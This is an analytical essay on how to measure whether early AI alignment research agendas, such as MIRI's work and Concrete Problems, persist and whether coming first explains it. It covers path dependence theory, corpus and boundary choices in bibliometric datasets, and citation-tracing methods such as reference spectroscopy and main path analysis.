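# Measuring how long alignment research agendas persist, and whether their early start is the reason

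## Agenda persistence, path dependence and the difference between them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It focuses mostly on systems that may one day match or exceed human ability. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history, dates the start of formal work to the 2000s, when a few writers began to use decision theory and Bayesian methods to reason about future AI systems. Online communities and research centres also formed around the subject in that decade. The history's account of those years centres on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

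Researchers disagree about how much that beginning still shapes their work. Some think that a handful of people set the field's framings before about 2017 and that those framings still guide its research. A framing consists of the concepts, assumptions and threat model (the account of how harm would come about) used to pose a problem. Others think that the field has moved on and that new research agendas have replaced the earlier ones. A research agenda is a line of work held together by a shared problem, method or group of people.

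In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, Clara Collier argues that the field has moved on. She writes that most researchers who take AI takeover seriously "have important disagreements with MIRI". They doubt that a single system will improve itself so fast that it overtakes humanity, and they expect future systems to be similar enough to present ones for current work to be useful. In a comment on the rebuttal *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier later conceded that her wording on the intelligence explosion was inaccurate. She stood by the narrower claim that the book's argument depends on a radical break between the first general AI and the systems before it.

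Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) describes a "partial paradigm shift" towards pragmatic and empirical work, starting around the time of OpenAI's founding in late 2015. He calls it partial because Paul Christiano, whose writings supplied most of the arguments for it, never secured a defensible research strategy. John Wentworth was more pessimistic, writing in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that his hope of seeing the field settle into a paradigm was "basically dead".

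*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a compilation of 323 dated events in the field's history, quantifies the shift. The share of events under "foundations and strategy", a heading that covers agent foundations, value learning, forecasting and broad reasoning about global risk, fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. The early share is six of nine events, and the late share is about five of 82, excluding grants. On these figures, foundational work hardly shrank, and its share fell because the rest of the field grew. The compiler warns that events from recent years were collected far more thoroughly than those from early years, so part of that growth is an artefact.

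Fewer people explicitly defend the view that early framings still direct research. Alex Turner comes closest. He argues in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) that the community's inherited terms distort its reasoning. Words such as "reward", "agent", "utility" and "power-seeking" carry connotations that nobody has justified, he says, and he believes that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to "subtle word games". He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours of work to them.

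Turner's claim is about vocabulary, and it does not show that anyone's agenda descends from an early text. Several of the words he objects to came from reinforcement learning (training by reward signals), not from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. One commenter proposed a useful check, which is to replace "reward" in a well-known argument about risk with a neutral phrase for whatever caused the reinforcement and see whether the argument still holds. The commenter thought it did, but Turner disagreed about at least a substantial part of the case for risk.

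*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a list of live agendas, gives firmer evidence that an older frame survives. For each agenda, the reviewers ask which "orthodox alignment problems" the work could help with, drawing the answers from a numbered list that includes the difficulty of specifying human values and the ability of a superintelligence to fool its supervisors. So the reviewers were still using an inherited list of problems to map the field in 2024. But they note that one agenda, adjusting models by training on their outputs, "implicitly questions this framing", and they estimate that it has more than 1,000 full-time workers. For capability and safety evaluations, which they estimate have over 100, they answer "none".

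### Candidate founding texts

A founding text is an early work that an investigator picks, before measuring anything, as a possible origin of later research. Picking afterwards would favour works that everyone already knows to have lasted. Six candidates recur in accounts of the field:

- **2008:** Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*. Argues that advanced AI systems of very different designs would tend to protect their goals, resist shutdown and acquire resources.
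- **2008:** Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Warns against imagining AI minds as human ones and argues that self-improvement could be abrupt.
- **2014:** Bostrom, *Superintelligence*. Argues that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and sets out the problem of controlling a system more capable than its makers.
- **2014:** MIRI's agent foundations agenda, by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Proposes mathematical work on idealised agents, including decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty.
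- **2016:** Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Lists five practical research problems for machine-learning systems.
- **2017:** Christiano and colleagues, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Trains agents on human judgements of which of two short clips shows better behaviour.

The list includes texts from before and after the shift that Ngo describes. He credits Amodei and Christiano with moving the field away from MIRI's approach, so a reader will find a good deal of persistence if the 2016 and 2017 papers count as founding texts, but much less if the count stops at 2014. Any result about "early" work should therefore be reported text by text.

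### Five things that can persist

Agenda persistence means that some part of an agenda is still present at a later date. Some parts can persist without others. A problem persists if people are still trying to solve it, a method persists if they still use it, and vocabulary persists if they still write in the same terms. The people persist if the same individuals are still at work, and an organisation persists if it still exists, even if its work has changed.

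MIRI shows that an organisation can give up its research method and still be concerned with the same problem. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) counted 11 research staff at MIRI and described their work as mathematical research on the nature of goals, agency and optimisation. Two years later, the *Shallow review* wrote that MIRI "is a policy org now". Soares and Yudkowsky had stayed, and the same problem still worried them, but the mathematical research now continued elsewhere. *A Genealogy* finds papers on agent foundations still appearing after the direction's recorded events had fallen to a single entry. Ngo favours agent foundations as a way to align systems built from neural networks, a use that he thinks both MIRI and Christiano overlooked.

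Reward modelling, the technique of learning a reward signal from human judgements, has its last entry in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* in 2017. The technique continued under another name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the compiler's search found 25 RLHF papers for 2021 and 1,777 for 2025. According to the compiler, the entries end because the technique had stopped being a safety topic and become standard practice. The method was very successful, but whether the agenda was too depends on whether one thinks its original purpose survived.

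A measure that follows people can mislead just as badly. Christiano co-wrote several agent foundations papers, then argued for "prosaic" alignment (aligning AI built with existing techniques), then worked on RLHF at OpenAI. By 2022, as Thomas and Eli record, he was at the Alignment Research Center, working on how to get a model to report what it knows. A count of surviving researchers would show complete continuity despite these changes. A word search can make the opposite error. In 2024 the reviewers relabelled prosaic alignment "iterative alignment", on the principle that practitioners should find the name acceptable. A search for the old phrase would have shown a decline, although only the label had changed.

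### What path dependence adds

The claim that early texts *still direct* research is causal, so showing that an agenda has lasted is not enough to establish it. Economists have a developed vocabulary for this kind of claim.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) modelled people choosing between rival technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Small chance events early on give one technology a lead in adoption, which improves it and attracts more adopters. The economy can become locked in to a technology that may not be the best, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies cannot easily dislodge. EH.net's article *Path Dependence* uses the example of railway gauges, where a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it. A research agenda plausibly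 works similarly, since each new participant brings colleagues, reviewers, shared tools and places to publish.

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) complained that the term had become a fashionable way of saying that history matters, and set out to define it. In a path-dependent process, the next outcome is xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ(hₜ), where hₜ is the history up to time t and Gₜ is a rule, possibly a random one, whose result can change with the order of past events. If the result depends on which events occurred but not on their order, Page writes xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ({hₜ}) and calls the process "phat-dependent", an anagram. For example, when jurors speak in turn, the process is phat-dependent if each juror considers only the number of votes already cast for guilt and innocence, and path-dependent if jurors also consider the order in which the others spoke.

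The distinction matters here because "it lasted because it came first" is a claim about order. In a second history with the same six texts, engineers might have published *Concrete Problems* in 2008, with the philosophical works following from 2014. The order mattered only if alignment research today would look different in that history. If it would look the same, coming first did nothing for any of the texts, although each may still have mattered by existing. Under the looser sense of path dependence, that a different early history would have led elsewhere, removing a text altogether would also be a fair comparison. The standard urn model of lock-in, which a later section works through, is only phat-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on which events occurred but not on their order.

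Page also distinguishes effects on the next outcome from effects on the long run. The California gold strike influenced where settlers went in the following years, but people would probably have moved west without it. Similarly, MIRI's agenda could have shaped what researchers did in 2016 without affecting what they do in 2026. A theorem shows that a process settles into a single long-run pattern, whatever its early history, if it has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them never change, and every state can be reached from every other. A permanent founder effect therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail. Large language models certainly changed the rules of alignment research, but a change from outside the field would not by itself make the early texts matter. The change would matter if alignment researchers had helped bring it about, and Ngo argues that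 they did, through their work on RLHF and on scaling up OpenAI's models.

Page shows that path dependence does not require the increasing returns in Arthur's model, where each adoption of an option encourages more, and that such returns are not sufficient for it either. Page also shows that constraints can produce path dependence, because money spent on one option is not available for another. This may be the more realistic mechanism in a field that for years had few donors and few trained researchers. Early path dependence also need not be rigid. Page compares it to common law, in which courts give weight to old decisions and sometimes overturn them.

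Persistence and path dependence can therefore occur separately. A problem might persist regardless of its early start, because anyone who thought about advanced AI would run into it. An early start might also have lasting effects even if the original agenda does not persist, and Collier describes something close to this. She thinks it likely that most people in the field chose it because of Yudkowsky, in one way or another, while most of them reject important parts of his view. If she is right, an early event determined who is in the field but left much of its framing open.

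### Rival explanations

An agenda may have lasted because its problem is real and unsolved. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) gives a possible example. "Literal genie" failures, in which an AI follows an instruction literally but not as intended, were a common topic in alignment writing in the 2010s, and Byrnes says that researchers who work on language models now commonly dismiss them. He expects these failures to return because he thinks future systems will depend on reward functions written in code. If he is right, interest in an old problem would revive for a reason unrelated to who raised it first, but any count of papers would show this as persistence.

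An agenda may also persist because the same people or funders keep supporting it. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, the foundation Open Philanthropy raised its spending on technical safety from $1.19 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021 and dominated the field's funding for much of that time. Its grants could have sustained an agenda of any age, but they did not obviously favour the oldest one. In 2017, $30 million of the $43.2 million it spent went to OpenAI in a single grant, and the genealogy's compiler thinks abstract agent theory stopped convincing donors after about 2020. Academic structure can have a similar effect. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that a discipline's boundaries shape what its members read, whom they work with and which trends they take seriously. These explanations are not fully separate from an early start, since a funder may have backed an agenda,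 or a discipline may have included it, because it was there first.

Outside events can also keep an agenda relevant, as with RLHF. Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained without it. A technique that useful to companies would have spread with or without a founding text. However, Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead. Ngo finds this implausible. If Christiano is right, usefulness alone does not explain why RLHF became the standard instead of the alternative, and its head start becomes a more plausible explanation.

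### The measures

Each of the following measures covers some of the five things but not others. None of them identifies a cause, because a high reading is compatible with path dependence and with every rival explanation above.

| Measure | What it observes | Problem | Method | Vocabulary | People | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation tracing | Chains of references from recent work back to a founding text; the lineage share is the fraction of chains that start there | Weakly: authors also cite out of courtesy or to disagree | Weakly, for the same reason | No | Yes, through author names | Only through stated affiliations |
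| Topic models | Groups of documents that share words or meanings, found by a statistical method without preset labels | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Successive agenda reviews | Lists of live agendas at different dates, matched entry by entry; the survival rate is the fraction still active | Yes, as the reviewers describe it | Yes | Partly, through agenda names | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher surveys | What researchers say about their work, their influences and when they entered the field | Yes, as reported | Yes, as reported | Only if asked | Yes | Yes |
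| Event logs | Dated foundings, closures, grants and major publications | Weakly | Weakly | Partly, through renamings | Partly | Yes |

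## Assembling the literature and drawing the field's boundary

Citation tracing and topic models both begin with a corpus, the set of papers and posts treated as the field. Alignment research has no standard corpus. In *How we define AI safety*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project that tracks trends in research, explains that it had to write its own definition because the field has no authoritative journal and the leading research repositories have no category for it. An investigator therefore has to decide which sources to search, which documents to keep, which years to cover and how to treat duplicates. Each decision can raise or lower the estimate of how long agendas persist.

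### Sources

Alignment researchers publish at conferences, on company blogs, on arXiv (a server for papers that may not have passed peer review) and on the Alignment Forum, a public forum that carries much research found in no journal or conference. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) gathered an unusually wide collection of this work: 707 arXiv papers, 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 1,326 articles from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 reports from outside arXiv and 23 books. Their main analysis used only the arXiv papers and forum posts. They thought this was unlikely to cause a strong bias because researchers often cross-post or announce their blog posts and reports on the forum.

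Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. Their largest group, 988 documents on the conceptual foundations of alignment, came mostly from the forum. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro searched the proceedings of ten academic conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 37 papers on agent foundations. The two categories do not match exactly, but a search confined to conferences clearly misses most of this work. Such a search would understate the persistence of MIRI's 2014 agenda and probably overstate that of *Concrete Problems*, which machine-learning researchers wrote for other machine-learning researchers.

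The choice of track within a conference matters too. Silva left out workshops, the "findings" volumes of the language-processing conferences, and the dataset and benchmark tracks. An agenda that mainly produces benchmarks, such as dangerous-capability evaluation, will look weaker in this corpus than it is.

Company output is even harder to compare. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts papers from Google DeepMind's index alongside posts from the OpenAI and Anthropic websites, and warns that adding a paper to an index is not the same as putting a post on the front page. If a company switched from one practice to the other, an agenda could seem to grow or shrink without any change in the research.

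### Rules for what to keep

Keyword searches take little effort and are easy to repeat. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) began with 102,329 papers published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, which left 11,831 papers. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 6,442 papers whose main topic it classified as safety or ethics.

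Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. Their corpus suits that purpose, but it would be a poor basis for testing whether *Concrete Problems* still shapes the field. They drew their safety terms from surveys that cover that paper's five problems, so the list includes "reward hacking", "scalable oversight" and "distributional shift". A paper that uses these 2016 terms is more likely to enter the corpus than an equally relevant paper that uses newer ones, which inflates the measured persistence of *Concrete Problems*. Collecting only papers that cite a founding text such as *Superintelligence* would be an extreme case of the same bias, because every paper in the corpus would trace back to that text regardless of what the rest of the field was doing.

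Keywords are also ambiguous. "Alignment", as Silva points out, can refer to matching up images as well as to human values, and "bias" can be statistical or social. Roytburg and Miller searched for the longer phrase "AI alignment research", but their list also included words as general as "testing" and "validation". When they tested the terms on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the safety terms matched 90.7% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41.3%. The 90.7% is probably too high, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the terms. The false-positive rate must be lower across the whole collection, since only about 12% of all papers matched any term.

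The language model removed many false matches. Two annotators checked 120 of its decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113. But all 120 papers had already passed the keyword search, so the check could not reveal relevant papers that the keywords had missed, which are the ones most likely to belong to a new agenda.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, selected groups of papers instead of single ones. They used a map of science from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which sorts publications into clusters according to who cites whom. They looked for work on robustness (reliable behaviour under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning. The selection had three steps:

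1. A keyword search found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used one of the terms and at least half were AI papers.
2. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters, dropping topics such as spelling correction.
3. They estimated from random samples how much of each remaining cluster was relevant, and kept the eight that reached 40%.

Toner and Acharya's estimates imply that roughly 12,500 of the 15,197 papers in the eight clusters were on topic. The method can find relevant papers that use none of the keywords, but an investigator who treated the eight clusters as the field would miss two of its founding texts, *Concrete Problems* and *Superintelligence*. Both fell in another cluster, a mixed group of 1,268 publications on AI risk and the future of AI, where the most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Toner and Acharya estimated that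 41% of this cluster was relevant, but fewer than half of its publications were AI papers, so it failed the first step and they described it in an appendix.

Within a cluster, the bias is in the opposite direction. Papers are clustered by their citation links, so tracing citations within a cluster will show strong continuity almost regardless of the topic. The clusters are also unstable. CSET updated the map in August 2021, before the brief appeared, and the eight clusters no longer existed in their earlier form. Toner and Acharya could only list the closest match for each. An agenda might seem to split or vanish between two versions of such a map because the algorithm had regrouped the papers.

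Some corpora depend on lists of people. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared AI ethics with AI safety. For ethics they took all 1,775 papers from its two main conferences. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they extended an earlier collection with papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. They took the names from earlier surveys, which they say include *Concrete Problems*. Such a list favours established people and organisations. A long career will count as persistence even if the researcher has changed agendas, as Christiano did, and a newcomer with a new agenda may be left out.

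Another way to select papers is by their resemblance to known ones. Kirchner and colleagues did this because arXiv output seemed to fall sharply after 2019, while the Alignment Forum kept growing. They had started from a bibliography compiled in 2020 and added later papers by hand, and they suspected they had missed many. So they trained a classifier to distinguish the alignment papers they already had from other papers that these cited. It was moderately accurate, scoring the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time when given one paper of each kind. They ran it on arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 papers that scored above their threshold, more than six times the original 707. With these papers included, arXiv output no longer declined and rose as fast as the forum's.

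Without this correction, a reader could have mistaken a gap in the collected papers for the end of several agendas. But the enlarged corpus probably overstates continuity, because a classifier trained on older alignment papers accepts new papers that resemble them.

Silva had a language model apply written definitions to 69,290 papers. In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Silva instructed it to choose ethics or safety when unsure, since a second stage could remove mistakes but could not recover papers already lost. This left 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers. In the second stage, Silva used a longer prompt to assess how central the concern was to each paper. Dropping those that treated it as a side note left 4,226 ethics papers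 and 2,182 safety papers.

A second model, Gemma 4, then repeated both stages on samples. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed less often on the second-stage test of centrality (85%, with a kappa of 0.46). Kappa falls when most papers receive the same label, as they did here, and a statistic less sensitive to this was 0.79.

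One of the study's authors also labelled all 131 disagreements between the models and agreed with the study's labels on 96. The study's labels did worse on the first-stage disagreements, where 12 of 30 were right. The 18 errors were all papers that had been kept but should have been dropped. These checks are more thorough than those behind most such datasets, but nobody reviewed the papers on which both models agreed, so if both wrongly rejected an unusual kind of safety paper, the error would remain.

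### Period and duplicates

The two large conference datasets begin in 2020, so they contain none of the six candidate founding texts and start well after the shift that Ngo dates to late 2015. An investigator can use them to see whether an agenda lasted from 2020 to 2025, but they omit agendas that ended before 2020, which makes survival look better than it was. Kirchner and colleagues cover earlier years, but their data end in March 2022. Joining their series to a later one would change both the sources and the definition of the field where the two meet.

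The last year of a dataset may also be incomplete. Roytburg and Miller had no 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, because the official collections did not yet include them. These two conferences supply 43% of the 2025 papers in Silva's corpus. An agenda published mainly there would appear to collapse in the final year of Roytburg and Miller's dataset. Raw counts also mislead because the ten conferences together accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. An agenda with the same number of papers in both years lost about two thirds of its share of the proceedings.

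A forum post, a preprint and a conference paper may all report the same result. A corpus that keeps all three counts that result three times, which inflates the apparent weight of agendas whose members publish in many venues. Roytburg and Miller excluded arXiv partly to avoid double counting, but this also left out recent and unreviewed work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh kept preprints and removed the duplicates.

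Duplicates are hard to remove because titles change between versions. Silva searched the new corpus for Roytburg and Miller's papers by matching titles within the same conference and year, and found 4,317 of 5,446 (79.3%). Some of the others were probably workshop papers, which Silva had excluded, but title matching would also miss any paper whose title had changed. Comparing authors and abstracts as well would catch more of these. The merged record should keep the earliest date, since a study of persistence needs to know when the work first appeared.

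### The same papers under two definitions

Two teams classified those 4,317 matched papers, so comparing their labels directly tests how much the boundary matters. The rows below give Roytburg and Miller's categories, and the columns give the classes from Silva's first stage.

| Category in the earlier dataset | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explainability | General machine learning |
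|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two datasets mostly match on ethics but not on safety. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety, Silva's model gave the same label to about 514 (27.3%). Even this share is probably too high, because the first stage was meant to keep doubtful papers. If the second stage confirmed these papers at the same rate as safety papers overall (68.8%), the share would fall to about 19%.

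Much of the disagreement comes from how safety is defined. Roytburg and Miller's prompt described it as the technical challenge of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and well behaved. Silva limited it to aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Silva took this narrower definition from leading AI companies' safety frameworks and recent research agendas, because it determines which risks lead those companies to act. Work on the robustness of image classifiers, or on how a model expresses uncertainty, therefore counts as safety in Roytburg and Miller's dataset but as reliability in Silva's.

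That accounts for the 31.0% in the reliability column, but not for the 32.1% in general machine learning, which have no safety, ethics or reliability focus under Silva's definitions. Silva's explanation is that these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as some papers on conservative reinforcement learning do. Widening the narrow definition to include reliability would raise agreement to 58.3%, and no reasonable widening would include the rest. Either model may have misclassified some of the remaining papers, and the comparison cannot separate such errors from real differences of definition.

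The broader dataset does not fully contain the narrower one. The percentages in the table imply that about 680 of the matched papers are safety papers by Silva's first-stage label, out of 3,172 in Silva's corpus. Even if all 1,129 unmatched papers were also in that corpus, more than 1,300 of its papers would still be missing from the earlier dataset. The absent 2025 proceedings must explain some of this gap, and the keyword search probably explains much of the rest. Comparing the two datasets as they stand would therefore mix a difference in definition with a difference in coverage.

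Some counts of the literature use wider boundaries than either. In *The state of global AI safety research*, ETO counted about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, including work on algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported that the Georgetown researchers behind a study based on ETO's data had deliberately chosen the broader definition, which was not restricted to existential risks.

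### Effects on a trend

The choice of boundary changes both the number of papers counted as continuing an agenda and the size of the field they are compared with. If 200 of the 1,882 matched safety papers continue some early agenda, its share of the field on the broad boundary is 10.6%. If all 200 also fit the narrow definition, its share there is 200 of 514 papers, or 38.9%. If all 200 are about reliability, which the narrow definition excludes, its share there is zero. An agenda with 200 papers could therefore appear dominant, minor or extinct, depending on the boundary and the papers' topics. There is a real risk that the narrow boundary would exclude work continuing *Concrete Problems*, because one of its five problems was robustness to distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those of its training.

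Some rules also create trends by themselves. Silva counts research on adversarial attacks as reliability when the target is a narrow vision model, and as safety when it is a large language model. This rule suits a study of which harms the field now takes seriously. But a research group that attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024, with similar methods, would enter the safety corpus only in 2024, and its agenda would look new. Toner and Acharya, writing in 2022, treated such attacks as central to safety research, and a single cluster devoted almost entirely to them made up 29% of the papers in their study.

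More generally, defining the field by either its present agendas or its early texts tends to exaggerate persistence. If investigators use present agendas, they leave out old ones that have died, which raises the survival rate. If they use early texts, they miss newcomers, so the field looks smaller than it is and the old agendas' share of it looks larger. Silva's categories come from agendas published in 2025, while Roytburg and Miller's keywords go back in part to 2016.

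The size of even a well-supported trend depends on where the field's boundary is drawn. Silva's confirmed safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, a 13-fold increase in share. The series from the generous first-stage screen has the same shape but is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher throughout, which Silva takes as evidence that the screen did not create the trend. That is right about the direction, but the ratio is much less certain, since adding 1.5 points to each end gives a rise from 2.0% to 7.9%, or about fourfold. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* separately supports the direction. It also used a language model to read titles and abstracts, and found that safety's share at three conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

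### A procedure with two boundaries

No boundary is correct for every purpose, so a persistence study should run each of its measures on a narrow one and a broad one. The two should come from the same collection of documents, so that only the definition differs between them:

1. Choose the founding texts and write both definitions before collecting anything. Start the period before the earliest text, which for the six candidates means before 2008.
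2. Collect conference papers, preprints, forum posts and company publications separately, and record the source of each. Results by source will show whether an agenda declined or its members moved to another venue.
3. Merge duplicates, keeping the earliest date and a note of every place where the work appeared.
4. Classify each document by its subject. Do not use citations to a founding text, membership of a list of authors or similarity to early papers as a test for inclusion.
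5. Keep reliability and explainability as a separate class, as Silva did. The narrow corpus is then the safety class alone, and the broad corpus adds the reliability class to it.
6. Check samples by hand from each period, including papers that the classifier rejected, because its error rate may change as the vocabulary does.
7. Calculate each measure on both corpora and publish both figures. If an agenda's share falls on both, the decline does not depend on this choice of definition. If it falls on only one, list the kinds of paper that make the difference, so that readers can judge whether these belong to the field.

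## Tracing citations back to early texts

A citation is direct evidence that an author knew of an earlier text, or at least of its title. Researchers who rename an agenda, as the 2024 reviewers did with prosaic alignment, can also keep citing the same papers, so a citation count may not show the false decline that a word search would. Eugene Garfield, a pioneer of citation indexing, made this argument in 1979. Hummon and Doreian (1989) quote it in *Connectivity in a Citation Network*, the paper that introduced main path analysis, which is explained below.

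Roytburg and Miller compared safety and ethics research by mapping co-authorship rather than citations, which they considered noisy and an imperfect signal of how a community receives ideas. Co-authorship data suits a question about who works with whom, but it cannot replace citations in a study of founding texts, because Bostrom's book could influence thousands of people who never wrote a paper with him.

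### Citation share

The simplest measure is the citation share, the fraction of a year's papers that cite a given founding text. Suppose 50 papers cite a text in one year and 200 cite it ten years later, while the field grows from 500 papers a year to 10,000. The number of citing papers quadruples, but the share falls from 10% to 2%. More people are using the text than before, but a claim that early texts still direct the field as a whole is about the share.

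The denominator should include only documents whose references the investigator can read. If 4,000 of the 10,000 later documents are forum posts and nobody has extracted their links, the 200 citations come from the other 6,000 documents, or 3.3% of them. The length of reference lists also matters. If the average list doubled from 20 references to 40, the text's share of all references fell tenfold, from 0.5% (50 of 10,000) to 0.05% (200 of 400,000), while the share of documents citing it fell fivefold.

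Most papers are cited less as they age, so a fall in a founding text's share from 10% to 2% does not necessarily mean that researchers have abandoned it. It is fairer to compare the text with others of the same age that began with a similar share. If those fell from 10% to 0.5%, the founding text has lasted unusually well. The investigator should choose the comparison texts from outside the list of founding texts, before looking at the later citations.

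### Peaks in the ages of cited works

Citation share can test only the texts that an investigator thought to choose. Reference publication year spectroscopy can suggest others. Marx, Bornmann and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting the historical roots of research fields by reference publication year spectroscopy*, introduced the method and named it after the spectra in which scientists look for peaks. It has three steps:

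1. Select the field's publications and extract all their references.
2. Count the references to each publication year, and look for early years that receive unusually many.
3. Find the cited works responsible for each peak.

To tell a peak from a general rise, the investigator compares each year's reference count with the median for the five years centred on it. Suppose a field's papers contain 300 references to works from 2012, 340 from 2013, 520 from 2014, 380 from 2015 and 430 from 2016. The median is 380, so the count for 2014 is 140 above it. The investigator would then check whether one text from 2014 accounts for most of the excess.

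Marx and colleagues tried the method on 23,443 papers about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that physicists first isolated in 2004. The clearest early peaks led to four historical works, among them Brodie's experiments on graphite in 1859–60 and a theoretical paper by Wallace from 1947. A review of the subject's history by specialists highlighted the same four and cited only two other publications from before 1960, both by a precursor of Brodie.

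This is good evidence that the method finds the works a field regards as its roots, but much weaker evidence that those works led to the later research. The 2004 papers announcing the discovery cited nothing published before 1981, and the discoverers did not discuss the history until three years later. Citations to Wallace rose immediately after the discovery, while citations to the three older or more chemical works took two more years to rise. Marx and colleagues offer two interpretations, which reference counts cannot distinguish. Researchers may have rediscovered papers that had influenced the field through a long and invisible chain of events, or they may have searched for predecessors after the discovery.

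I. J. Good's 1965 essay on an "ultraintelligent machine" is a likely candidate for an early peak in the alignment literature's citations, because that literature cites few other works of that age. A peak there would show that alignment researchers now treat Good as a forerunner, but they could have begun to do so long after their agendas were in place. An investigator could check by plotting citations to Good by year and comparing them with the dates of the agendas.

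The method is less useful for the six candidate founding texts, which were all published between 2008 and 2017. Papers cite so many recent works that single ones no longer stand out, and Marx and colleagues ended their search for peaks at 1990 for graphene and 1970 for solar cells. Two of the six texts date from 2008 and two from 2014, so a peak in either year would have to be broken down by cited work. A peak in 2017 might come from *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the architecture behind modern language models, rather than from Christiano's paper on human preferences.

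The result also depends on which papers are included. *Revolutions in science* (2022) warns that too many peripheral publications lead to mistakes in identifying the roots. In *Telling the Early Story of Solar Energy Meteorology*, Scheidsteger and Haunschild (2019) studied a new, interdisciplinary field that no keyword search could capture adequately, so they chose one highly important "marker" paper and analysed all the publications that other papers had cited together with it. Alignment has a similar problem, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would be a poor marker because the analysis would favour works that its readers also cite.

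### Main path analysis

Neither of these methods can detect indirect descent. If a 2026 paper cites a 2022 paper that cites a 2017 paper, the 2026 paper may draw heavily on the 2017 one without citing it. Main path analysis follows such chains by treating the literature as a network, with papers as points and citations as links, and looking for the links that connect the most work.

Consider a network of six papers, with arrows running from the cited paper to the paper that cites it: A→C, A→D, B→D, C→E, D→E and D→F. A and B are the early texts, since they cite nothing in the network. E and F are the recent work, since nothing cites them yet. Five paths lead from early to recent work: A–C–E, A–D–E, A–D–F, B–D–E and B–D–F.

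Hummon and Doreian proposed several ways to count how much traffic each link carries. Batagelj, in *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis*, added a simpler one, the search path count, which is the number of complete paths that use the link. For a link from u to v the formula is

N(u,v) = N⁻(u) × N⁺(v),

where N⁻(u) is the number of paths from any early text to u, and N⁺(v) is the number of paths from v to any recent paper. The calculation has four steps:

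1. Give each early text N⁻ = 1. Then move forward in time, adding up the N⁻ values of the papers that each paper cites. C gets 1, and D gets 1 + 1 = 2.
2. Give each recent paper N⁺ = 1. Then move backward, adding up the N⁺ values of the papers that cite each paper. C gets 1, D gets 2, A gets 1 + 2 = 3 and B gets 2.
3. Multiply the two numbers for every link, as in the table below.
4. Start from the early text with the most onward paths and follow the heaviest link at each point until the path ends.

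| Link | N⁻ of the cited paper | N⁺ of the citing paper | Search path count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A→D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B→D | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C→E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D→E | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D→F | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The main path runs from A to D, then to E or F, which tie. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of citations, so the method works for very large networks.

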